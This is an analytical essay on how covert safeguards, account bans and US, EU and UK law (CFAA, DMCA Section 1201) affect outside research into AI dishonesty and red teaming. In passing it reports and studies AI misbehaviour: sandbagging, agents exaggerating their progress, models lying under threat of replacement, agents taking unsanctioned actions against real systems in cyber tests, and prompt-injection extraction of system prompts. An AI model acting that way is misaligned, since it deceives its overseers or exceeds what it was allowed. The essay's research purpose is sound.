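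Researchers objected within hours to Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics feared the limits, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. By June 10 Anthropic had reversed course. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company made the same apology to WIRED, which broke the news of the reversal according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

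In an explanation that Willison also quotes, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that the visible version might at first block more harmless requests.

According to the June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the apps now goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user sees a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have the fallback model answer automatically instead, and the response then records the switch.

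### Why a hidden change is worse than a block

When a developer blocks a request, the researcher can count and report the missing result. If the developer instead covertly alters the answer, the researcher records it as genuine, and the results look complete even though some of them reflect the developer's intervention rather than the model.

The error could make a model look more or less honest than it is. Suppose an agent tends to exaggerate its progress on an AI engineering job. If a hidden safeguard makes it give a vague answer, the exaggeration disappears from the data. Suppose instead that the agent would have done the job honestly and well, but the safeguard makes it hand in weak work without saying so. Researchers treat sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as a kind of deception. An outsider could publish a finding that Claude sandbags when the cause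 was a filter Anthropic had added.

Paired designs such as MASK and DecepEval are especially vulnerable to hidden safeguards, because they depend on the same model answering with and without pressure. If the pressured prompt triggers a safeguard and the neutral one does not, the researcher will mistake the safeguard's effect for an effect of pressure. Repeating the experiment might not reveal the mistake, because the same prompt would trigger the safeguard again. A second laboratory whose requests were not flagged might fail to reproduce the result, and neither team would know why.

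The Fable 5 limits would have affected few honesty tests, since most are unrelated to training large models. Anthropic had also published the policy, so careful readers knew that the interventions existed, but not which answers they had changed. The tests at risk were those checking whether an agent reports honestly on AI research, which outsiders have good reason to examine.

Even with the visible version, a researcher who turns on automatic fallback and saves only the text of each reply will record some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Saving the whole response avoids this. Outside researchers also can't use Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, because Anthropic gives it only to trusted partners. Anthropic says it chose between the two versions according to context for its own evaluations, so it can observe behavior that Fable 5's safeguards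 would interrupt.

### Suspensions with little explanation

Midjourney's suspension of Reid Southen is the best-documented case of a company closing a tester's account. In December 2023 Southen, a concept artist who has worked on *The Hunger Games* and other films, noticed that the latest version of Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of film stills. He easily repeated the result with several films. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it retaliation. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) also reports that the ban followed Southen's public criticism. Southen and Marcus then investigated the problem together and wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney had banned them three times.

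Southen also co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor proposal with Longpre, so most of what is known comes from him and his collaborators. Longpre and colleagues say that Midjourney gave neither warning nor justification. The order of events fits either retaliation or automatic enforcement against someone who was visibly generating copies of protected images. Midjourney did not refund the subscriptions, and the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. Opening new accounts was difficult because the company also banned credit cards and email addresses. The wiped history matters most for research, since a tester who relies on the company's servers to store prompts and answers can lose the evidence along with the account.

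A ban at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to learn why an account was restricted. OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher wrote about gaining control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, the researcher denied having used OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and by October 28 OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* differs slightly, reporting that log4j had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to reverse-engineer the television.

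Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded that nobody should lose an account merely for reverse-engineering a device. He said the blocks were largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. The television work was unrelated to testing models for lies, but it resembled an attack, and the automated checks apparently could not distinguish it from one. They could also mistake a dishonesty test for an attack if it used a scripted series of pressure prompts, with new wording after every refusal.

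Google uses one login for all its services, so a violation in an AI tool could eventually lock someone out of decades of email, photographs and documents. TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* reports that several developers lost accounts in 2026 after experimenting with Gemini 4 Neon and Google AI Studio, and that Google confirmed it had banned some people by "mistake". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replied to one of the developers that the company had restored the account. Many of the complaints concerned people who had connected a Gemini subscription to outside software instead of paying for API access.

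Google later narrowed the penalty for breaking the terms of Antigravity, its programming tool, so that violators lose access only to Antigravity. A researcher who tests Gemini through another Google product can't count on the same treatment. Some users told each other they would switch to throwaway accounts, which protects their email but makes a legitimate tester look more suspicious.

### Appeals

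Appeals have become more widely available since early 2024. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies at that time and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Kiến Thức reports that by October 2026 users could appeal at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI provides a web form and a link in the suspension email. Google sends instructions with the notice, and some of its developer tools have separate forms. Anthropic requires users to sign in with the suspended account to reach its form, so they can use it only if the system still lets them in.

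The three companies have not published a common time limit for appeal decisions. A delay can end a researcher's study. Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous work needs continued access to a model that does not change, but developers now replace their models every few months. A researcher who wins an appeal after ten weeks may find that the half-tested version is no longer available.

A restriction is also hard to appeal when users don't know the reason for it. TechRadar describes Google's process as largely automated and says users could not find out exactly what they had done wrong. Google's announced improvement, wider use of text-message verification, helps users prove their identity but doesn't tell them which prompt caused the restriction, which a researcher needs to know to redesign the test.

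### How a closed account changes the lie rate

An invented example shows how far enforcement can move a result. A researcher plans 200 runs of each of five scenario types on one model. If nothing interrupts the work, the results are these:

| Scenario type | Runs | Lies | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| A small reward for a pleasing answer | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| A tight deadline | 200 | 12 | 6% |
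| An instruction to tell a false story | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| A threat of replacement, repeated after each refusal | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |

Now suppose the developer closes the account as soon as the researcher begins the last type. The data contain 44 lies in 800 runs, a rate of 5.5%, which is less than half the true rate. The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it accounts only for chance in the runs that took place. For 800 runs it is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the researcher would report a range of roughly 3.9% to 7.1%, which does not include the true rate.

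The size of the error depends on two things. If *m* is the share of planned runs that are missing, *p* the lie rate in the runs that remain and *q* the rate the missing runs would have had, then

measured rate − true rate = *m*(*p* − *q*).

Here that is 0.2 × (5.5 − 40), or −6.9 percentage points. Losing a few runs that are very different from the rest distorts the result much more than losing many that resemble the rest.

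The same arithmetic can distort comparisons between companies. If two models lie at the same rate but only one developer closes the researcher's account, the measured rate will be 5.5% for that developer's model and 12.4% for the other, so the first model will look more honest.

Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, could not consistently include the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in a study of misbehaving agents because the providers' cybersecurity safeguards interfered. Researchers also routinely leave out failed runs. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tests whether agents make false claims to customers in eight lines of business, excludes provider errors before it calculates a rate of deception. Excluding random outages is sensible, but if some of the errors were policy blocks, the exclusion would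 remove the runs that matter. With at most 64 scored rounds in each experimental condition, losing a few could shift the result.

One way to limit the damage is to average the rates of the scenario types instead of pooling all the runs, as *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* does with its eight lines of business. If the account in the example were restricted after 50 runs of the last type, with 20 lies, pooling would give 64 lies in 850 runs, or 7.5%, while averaging the five rates would still give 12.4%. But averaging can't make up for a type with no runs.

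Researchers can also shuffle the scenarios so that an early closure cuts into every type about equally. If the account closed halfway through a shuffled test, the expected rate would stay close to 12.4%, and the margin of error would grow only from about 2.0 to 2.9 points. Shuffling doesn't help when the developer leaves the account open and blocks one type of request.

Whatever the test's design, the researcher can publish the number of missing runs and the lowest and highest rates of lying they allow. If none of the 200 lost runs had produced a lie, the overall rate would be 4.4%. If all of them had, it would be 24.4%. That range is too wide to rank models, but reporting it avoids overstating what the test established. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, similarly lists for each model the cases in which its attacking program failed to produce a usable attack, and does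 not count them as successful resistance by the target.

None of these repairs works if the developer secretly changes the answers. Suppose the developer had altered those in the last scenario type so that only 10 of the 200 were lies. The researcher would count 54 lies in 1,000 runs, or 5.4%, and would see no missing data and have no reason to publish a wider range.

The bias is upward when the lost scenarios would have produced fewer lies than the rest. If the account closed before the researcher asked the neutral questions but after the other four types, the measured rate would be 120 in 800, or 15%. Neutral questions rarely trigger a filter, but crude pressure may, and it doesn't always increase deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived less when Xu and colleagues used four inducements at once, because it refused more often. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian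 and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for automated attacks designed to draw harmful content from models. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded open-weight model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm in general, and 5.3% when they named a specific harm. If a provider had blocked the specific requests, the remaining data would have made the model look easier to attack than it was. A downward bias still seems more likely in honesty tests, because inducements strongly increase deception in most models, but a researcher can't assume it without knowing what the missing prompts would have produced.

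### How strong the evidence of a chilling effect is

Researchers can also lose data before they send a single prompt. Someone who expects to lose their account for running a threat scenario may drop it or write a milder one. The finished study then has no missing runs to report, and readers see only the milder test.

Longpre et al. describe several forms of this caution, based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a method, then do only what those people did without being punished. Some choose milder attacks or less contentious subjects because they are unsure how the company or other researchers will react. Others share findings only with close contacts, which delays public warnings and makes results harder to reproduce. Losing an account is a strong deterrent because researchers often use the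 same account for other work.

They also report that, to their knowledge, researchers doing public interest work had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect people's anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or how many suspensions there were. The group was campaigning for a safe harbor, so it had a reason to stress the obstacles.

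Longpre and colleagues call their own sample imperfect. It consists of people who chose to do safety research and leaves out anyone who stayed away, lacked access or feared legal trouble, so it probably misses the people who were most deterred. But informal discussions among colleagues who share a grievance may also exaggerate how common the problem is. The sample can show that some researchers are deterred, but not how many. The evidence is firmer for research on social media. A November 2023 Ars Technica article, which Longpre and colleagues cite, reported that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear of being sued. A comparable count for AI would have to include people who had abandoned projects or never begun them.

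There is also substantial evidence that terms of service have not stopped adversarial research. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that enforcement was "often lax" at OpenAI, whose models were among the most studied even though researchers were nervous. Feffer and colleagues collected 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. *AgentRedBench* ran its attacks on eight closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through their ordinary commercial APIs and published the results in June 2026.

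A count of published work can't measure the work that people gave up, though. The 228 also include exercises by developers such as Anthropic and Meta, which don't need permission to test their own models. Many researchers also avoid the problem by using models they can run themselves. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that work was concentrated on Meta's Llama models as well as OpenAI's, partly for this reason. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said that overcautious safeguards were pushing him to buy hardware and use alternative models. This substitution keeps the number of papers high but moves attention away from the products most people use.

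In the clearest example, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to run adversarial tests on closed models, received no reply and did not test those models. Their main experiments used five open-weight models whose licenses allow such testing. The team was better placed than most because it included four Google employees and had authorized access to one proprietary model family. It was studying harmful content rather than lies, but an honesty researcher who asked first would run into the same problem.

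The omission affected what the team could conclude. When they repeated the experiments on the proprietary model they were allowed to test, the same features of the instructions made attacks more or less successful, but the attacks succeeded less often overall. Results from open models were therefore a fair guide to which methods worked, but they did not reliably show how often those methods would work on a closed model. A user deciding whether to trust a commercial model needs that success rate, and the team could not supply it for models from the companies that never answered.

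## When anti-hacking and copyright law could apply

A developer that wants to do more than close a researcher's account might turn to two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Both allow private lawsuits, and violating either can, unlike a breach of contract, lead to criminal charges in some cases.

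Neither anti-hacking law nor copyright law fits an ordinary honesty test well. The legal risk is much greater if a researcher keeps using a service after the developer has told them to stop, or extracts material that the developer keeps hidden on its servers.

### What a CFAA claim requires

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The provision covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including the servers that run ChatGPT and Claude.

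Someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, because they have no permission to use the computer. A researcher with a paid account has permission, but it is harder to tell whether that researcher "exceeds authorized access". Congress defined this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, prosecutors argued that people exceeded their access whenever they broke an employer's or a website's rules. On that reading, a researcher who jailbreaks a model in breach of the usage policy could be committing a federal crime.

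A private company that sues must also prove harm, usually at least $5,000 of loss within a year. It can count reasonable spending on investigating the incident, assessing the damage and restoring its systems. It can count lost revenue only if the service was interrupted, which rules out sales lost to bad publicity.

Staff time alone can meet the CFAA's $5,000 minimum for loss. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, counted the hours that Facebook employees had spent responding to the defendant. At $150 an hour, an engineer would reach the threshold in 34 hours. Companies sometimes fall short, though. A jury found in 2024 that Booking.com had violated the CFAA over access to Ryanair's website, but the trial judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss. California's anti-hacking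 law has no such minimum, and companies often sue under both laws.

### Van Buren and Sandvig

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

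Most honesty tests use only access that the researcher is allowed, because the researcher types into the same text box as every other customer. Intending to catch the model lying does not change which parts of the computer the researcher has entered. But the Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether a contract can too, so a developer could still argue that its usage policy puts some answers off limits.

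A year earlier, a federal trial court in Washington had considered research much more like AI testing. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers asked the court to declare that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. Judge John Bates concluded that breaking such terms would not violate the CFAA, and he dismissed the case as moot. The researchers got most of what they wanted, but a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

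### After a notice to stop

An open account is a researcher's best defense under the CFAA, but the researcher may lose that defense once the developer withdraws permission. Power Ventures ran a site that let people manage several social networks, and it accessed Facebook with those users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaching the terms of use alone would not have violated the CFAA, but that Power had no authorization once it received the letter.

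A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a similar position, particularly if the developer has told the researcher in writing not to use the service at all. A warning about one kind of prompt is weaker evidence that the researcher has lost permission to use the service. For example, OpenAI's 2024 emails about o1's reasoning told users to stop an activity but did not bar them from using ChatGPT.

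The most important recent ruling concerns AI agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had warned Perplexity before the launch that its AI products would not be authorized in the store, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In March 2026 a trial judge relied on *Power Ventures* to order Perplexity to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

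On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the panel that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA or California's equivalent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the panel reasoned that when a customer directs the agent, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* remains a precedent for cases where a person receives a notice and continues to access the computers.

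The ruling helps people who build testing tools more than people who use them. If a researcher runs someone else's auditing program, the program's author has a good argument that only the researcher accessed the model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's bulletin on security research law, points out that responsibility therefore stays with the person running the program.

Who accessed a system also matters when the test subject is an agent. If a researcher sends a commercial shopping agent to a real store to see whether the agent reports its purchases honestly, the researcher is the one accessing the store and needs permission. An agent may also do things nobody asked for. The same issue of *Policy Pulse* reports that in late July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. A researcher who did not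 expect an agent to break into a website could argue that they did not access it intentionally. Researchers can avoid the problem by using simulated websites.

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of products or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them.

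A lying model may not satisfy the first part, because an agent's false report involves no break-in and a prosecutor could reasonably call it a quality defect. The word "safety" appears only in the third part, which concerns how the researcher uses the findings, so it does not clearly widen the kinds of flaw that count. A researcher has a better argument when the dishonesty conceals a security problem, such as when an agent falsely claims to have completed a security audit.

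Another part of the policy is more useful for honesty research because it applies whether or not the work counts as security research. Prosecutors are not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. For example, the department said it would not prosecute people for creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites. This protection has a limit like the one in *Power Ventures*. Prosecutors may treat a person as unauthorized after a company has expressly revoked all access, for example in a clear written demand that the person received and understood.

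The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges and companies can still sue. It gives defendants no rights in court, and the department can change it. The department has also been revising its separate advice to organizations on vulnerability disclosure to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. That advice might persuade more companies to authorize testing, but it would not oblige them to.

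### Whether a refusal is a lock

Section 1201 began as an anti-piracy law. Congress added it in 1998 to strengthen copyright owners' protection in the digital environment (Library of Congress, 2024). DVD encryption is the standard example. The film is a copyrighted work, and a player needs a key to show it. Someone who breaks the encryption without the copyright owner's permission has circumvented an access control, even if they never copy the film.

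To apply the statute to a chatbot, a developer has to identify a copyrighted work and a technical measure that controls access to it. Under the statute, such a measure requires information, a process or a treatment to be applied with the owner's authority to gain access to the work.

A refusal does not fit this description well, because it usually doesn't block access to anything that already exists. If a model declines to write a false press statement, no such statement is stored on the server. If the model does write one, the text probably has no copyright, since US law requires a human author. The developer could respond that the model itself is a copyrighted program. But a person whose request the model refused was already using that program, and rewording the request gives them no access to its code.

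A separate filter may withhold an answer that the model has already written, in which case there is an existing text to access. That text is still machine-written, however, and researchers usually bypass the filter by making the model write a different answer.

An account ban comes closer to an access control, because a login page stands between the public and the program. But a researcher who registers again goes through the login in the normal way, with credentials the company issued. In 2024, the Copyright Office agreed with researchers that neither using jailbreak prompts nor opening a new account after a suspension violates Section 1201 on its own, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

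Judges have also refused to treat a request as an access control. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a Section 1201 claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI for ignoring "robots.txt" files, which websites use to ask automated programs to stay out. He compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. A ban in a usage policy is the same kind of request, so the ruling would make it harder for a developer to argue that its written rules are access controls.

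Hidden material is a harder case. The users who got an OpenAI model to decipher copied reasoning in July 2026 did something close to decrypting a work, which the statute names as a form of circumvention. Their best defense would be that nobody owns a copyright in the reasoning because a model wrote it. That defense fails for many system prompts, because people write them and a long one may well be original enough for copyright.

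Researchers worry about a claim this weak because of the penalties. A company suing under Section 1201 can ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court treated each of MASK's 1,000 public examples as a separate act, the total would be $200,000 to $2.5 million. Criminal charges require a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which would exclude most academic work.

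Section 1201 has exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*), and regulators have added a broader exemption for security research. But the security testing exception requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer. So does the broader exemption, unless the program runs on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired. A researcher can therefore use the broader exemption to test a model on their own machine without permission, but not one on OpenAI's servers.

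### The exemption that researchers asked for

Every three years the Copyright Office considers new exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The request for an AI research exemption began with a 2023 petition from Jonathan Weiss. It was one of seven proposed new classes and concerned research into bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). Supporters then argued for a wider class covering "trustworthiness", which would have suited studies of lying better.

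Supporters of the request included academic researchers, the industry group Hacking Policy Council, and HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. Shayne Longpre, lead author of the 2024 safe harbor proposal, was on the panel at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in favor of the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, also wrote in favor of an exemption, modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

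The opposition came mostly from the entertainment industry. It included a coalition of film, music and video game trade associations, the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a trade group for app makers. No major AI developer was on the hearing's list of panelists. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* reports that opponents argued supporters had not identified any technical protection on generative AI that the law would stop them from bypassing. Opponents also called the proposal too broad and the record behind it "sparse, undeveloped". Supporters replied that the exemption would apply only to computer programs, not to films or music.

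The opponents' first point was a good one and largely explains the result. In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered, but she traced the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms and said an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). Even with the exemption, a developer could have closed a researcher's account just as easily. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research and that the matter was outside Section 1201, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

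Supporters soon described the refusal as a partial victory, because researchers need no exemption to use jailbreak prompts if those prompts do not violate Section 1201. The Librarian's exemptions have legal force, but the Register's reading of the statute in a case where no exemption was granted is only advice, and a judge may disagree with it. The reading also covers the techniques taken alone, so a researcher who combined a jailbreak with decryption could not rely on it. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, therefore overstated the protection when he told Alger (2024) that good-faith researchers could now use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* more cautiously notes that the ruling fell short of the full protection supporters had sought.

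The U.S. Copyright Office is holding a new rulemaking on exemptions that will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026. In its *Developer policy update*, the code-sharing site GitHub had invited developers to contribute and named safety research and model inspection among the emerging problems. On October 28, the Copyright Office announced ten classes for public comment, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It also intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue.

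AI research has not been confirmed as one of the ten. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists six, including captioning, disc playback, smart televisions and repair, and none concerns AI research. The first round of comments closes on December 7, 2026. If nobody petitioned for AI research this time, supporters will probably have to wait for the next cycle.

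### The five steps under both laws

The ratings below are estimates based on the wording of the statutes and the rulings above. They are for a researcher who uses their own account, tests only the model and does not interrupt the service.

| Step | CFAA risk | Section 1201 risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask questions with known answers | Very low | Very low | The researcher uses the service as any customer does |
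| 2. Give the model a role and a motive to mislead | Low | Very low | An invented motive changes the prompt, not the parts of the computer that the researcher enters |
| 3. Persist after a refusal or filter | Low with an open account; high after a ban and a written demand to stay away | Low | A refusal conceals no copyrighted work, but continued use after notice resembles *Power Ventures* |
| 4. Ask for hidden reasoning | Very low for displayed summaries; moderate for coaxing out hidden text; high for decrypting it | Low to moderate for reasoning; moderate for a system prompt | Hidden text may be an off-limits area, and people often write system prompts |
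| 5. Train a lie detector on outputs | Low | Low | The training happens on the researcher's own computer, using text that the model has already supplied |

Contract and anti-hacking law can treat the same work very differently, as step 5 shows. Anthropic's terms forbid the detector without permission, but after *Van Buren* the CFAA is poorly suited to controlling what people do with information they were entitled to receive. Collecting the outputs could still create a legal problem if the researcher evaded technical limits to do it.

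Step 4 is the most likely to produce a serious lawsuit. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI model, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under the CFAA and other laws. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical credentials to gain access and prompt injection to extract the model's system prompt. A researcher has a different purpose, but under the CFAA purpose matters less than whether the researcher had a right to the information.

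The alleged use of false credentials also raises a risk under fraud law, separate from both statutes. Xiao and colleagues had designed a study of online age checks to avoid unauthorized access, but a legal clinic told them that the false information they planned to submit was the greater problem. They warn that anti-fraud laws, including the federal wire fraud statute, can apply to AI audits that use false identities or data.

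Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deceiving someone. Falsely telling a model that it will lose its job does not deceive a person, and normally gains the researcher no money or property. Giving a false name and employer to obtain free research credits is much riskier. A researcher who registers under a false identity after a ban could face questions under both the CFAA and fraud law.

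### OpenAI's "hacking" claim against The New York Times

OpenAI has described adversarial prompting as hacking in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and attached examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, alleging that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI, the person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use.

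The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. The two sides disagreed about motives, but both described something like step 3 of the test plan.

The accusation had little legal effect. OpenAI made it in the background to a motion to dismiss that brought no CFAA or Section 1201 claim. Judge Stein, who later decided the Ziff Davis claim, ruled on the motion in spring 2025, dismissing some claims but letting the main copyright claims proceed. He had to decide whether the newspaper had described a valid case, and he made no finding that its prompting was hacking. The litigation was moving toward summary judgment in 2026, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

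OpenAI may still be able to argue that the examples were unrepresentative, which is a fair objection when a result takes thousands of attempts to produce. An honesty researcher can expect the same objection and answer it by publishing the number of attempts. The word "hack" is more worrying for a researcher without the Times's lawyers, because a university that receives a letter containing it may stop a project before anyone has checked whether the claim has merit.

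### The cost of a weak claim

Rulings since 2024 mostly support Henderson and Lemley's view that these two statutes offer developers little help. But even a defendant who is likely to win has to pay for a defense, because each side in a US court normally pays its own lawyers. The judge in a Section 1201 case may order the loser to pay the winner's fees, but the CFAA has no such provision.

Some invented figures show how little the chance of losing can matter. Suppose that a researcher would spend $200,000 on lawyers to defend a CFAA claim, and would have a 5% chance of losing and owing another $20,000. Once the developer sues, the expected cost is

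$200,000 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $201,000.

If the researcher had a 20% chance of losing, the expected cost would be $204,000. A ruling that weakens the developer's claim therefore saves the researcher little, unless it discourages the developer from suing or lets a judge end the case early.

Even a successful defense can take a long time. Perplexity lost in the trial court and won on appeal nine months after Amazon sued. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for further proceedings. The ruling left Amazon free to pursue contract and tort theories. Few universities would pay for a dispute of that length over one study, and a graduate student could not afford one.

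### Europe and the United Kingdom

A researcher outside the United States may also face local criminal law. In the European Union, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" when the person infringes a security measure to get in, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. This is close to the result in *Sandvig* and should protect most of the test plan. Getting past a login or decrypting hidden text would be harder to defend. Each country writes its own offense, so researchers need to check the law where they work. EU copyright law has its own rules against circumvention.

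Some European governments are considering statutory protection for security researchers. Latvia published a draft in July 2026 that would allow people to probe the systems of essential service providers and other regulated organizations. *Policy Pulse* criticizes the draft for making protection depend largely on whether the system was harmed, so that a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system failed. The draft is about finding vulnerabilities, and a false answer from a chatbot would probably not count as one.

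The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent for access "of the kind in question", so a prosecutor could argue that permission to chat with a model does not extend to extracting its hidden text. Asking ordinary questions through a valid account carries little risk. The Act has no defense for research in the public interest.

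One of two attempts at reform before Parliament in 2026 was a draft defense in the National Security Bill. It would have covered only UK nationals with a current charter from the UK Cyber Security Council, and only for scanning systems. Analysts estimated that about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals would qualify and that independent researchers would not, according to the June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The defense would not cover testing a chatbot for dishonesty, because questioning a chatbot is not scanning.

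The other attempt is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, sponsored by members of several parties in the House of Lords. It would require the government to report within 12 months on whether good-faith security researchers need a defense, but would not create one. The September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that, as of September 3, 2026, the committee considering the bill had not reached the amendment and had one more sitting scheduled, for September 9. The sponsors could raise it again at a later stage of the bill.

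## The 2024 proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors released their safe harbor paper together with an open letter to AI companies. Most worked at American universities on subjects such as red teaming, privacy, security and law, and they developed the proposal in response to obstacles in their own research. The group adapted an idea that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had published in 2022 for research on social media, where companies had also used their terms of service to block researchers.

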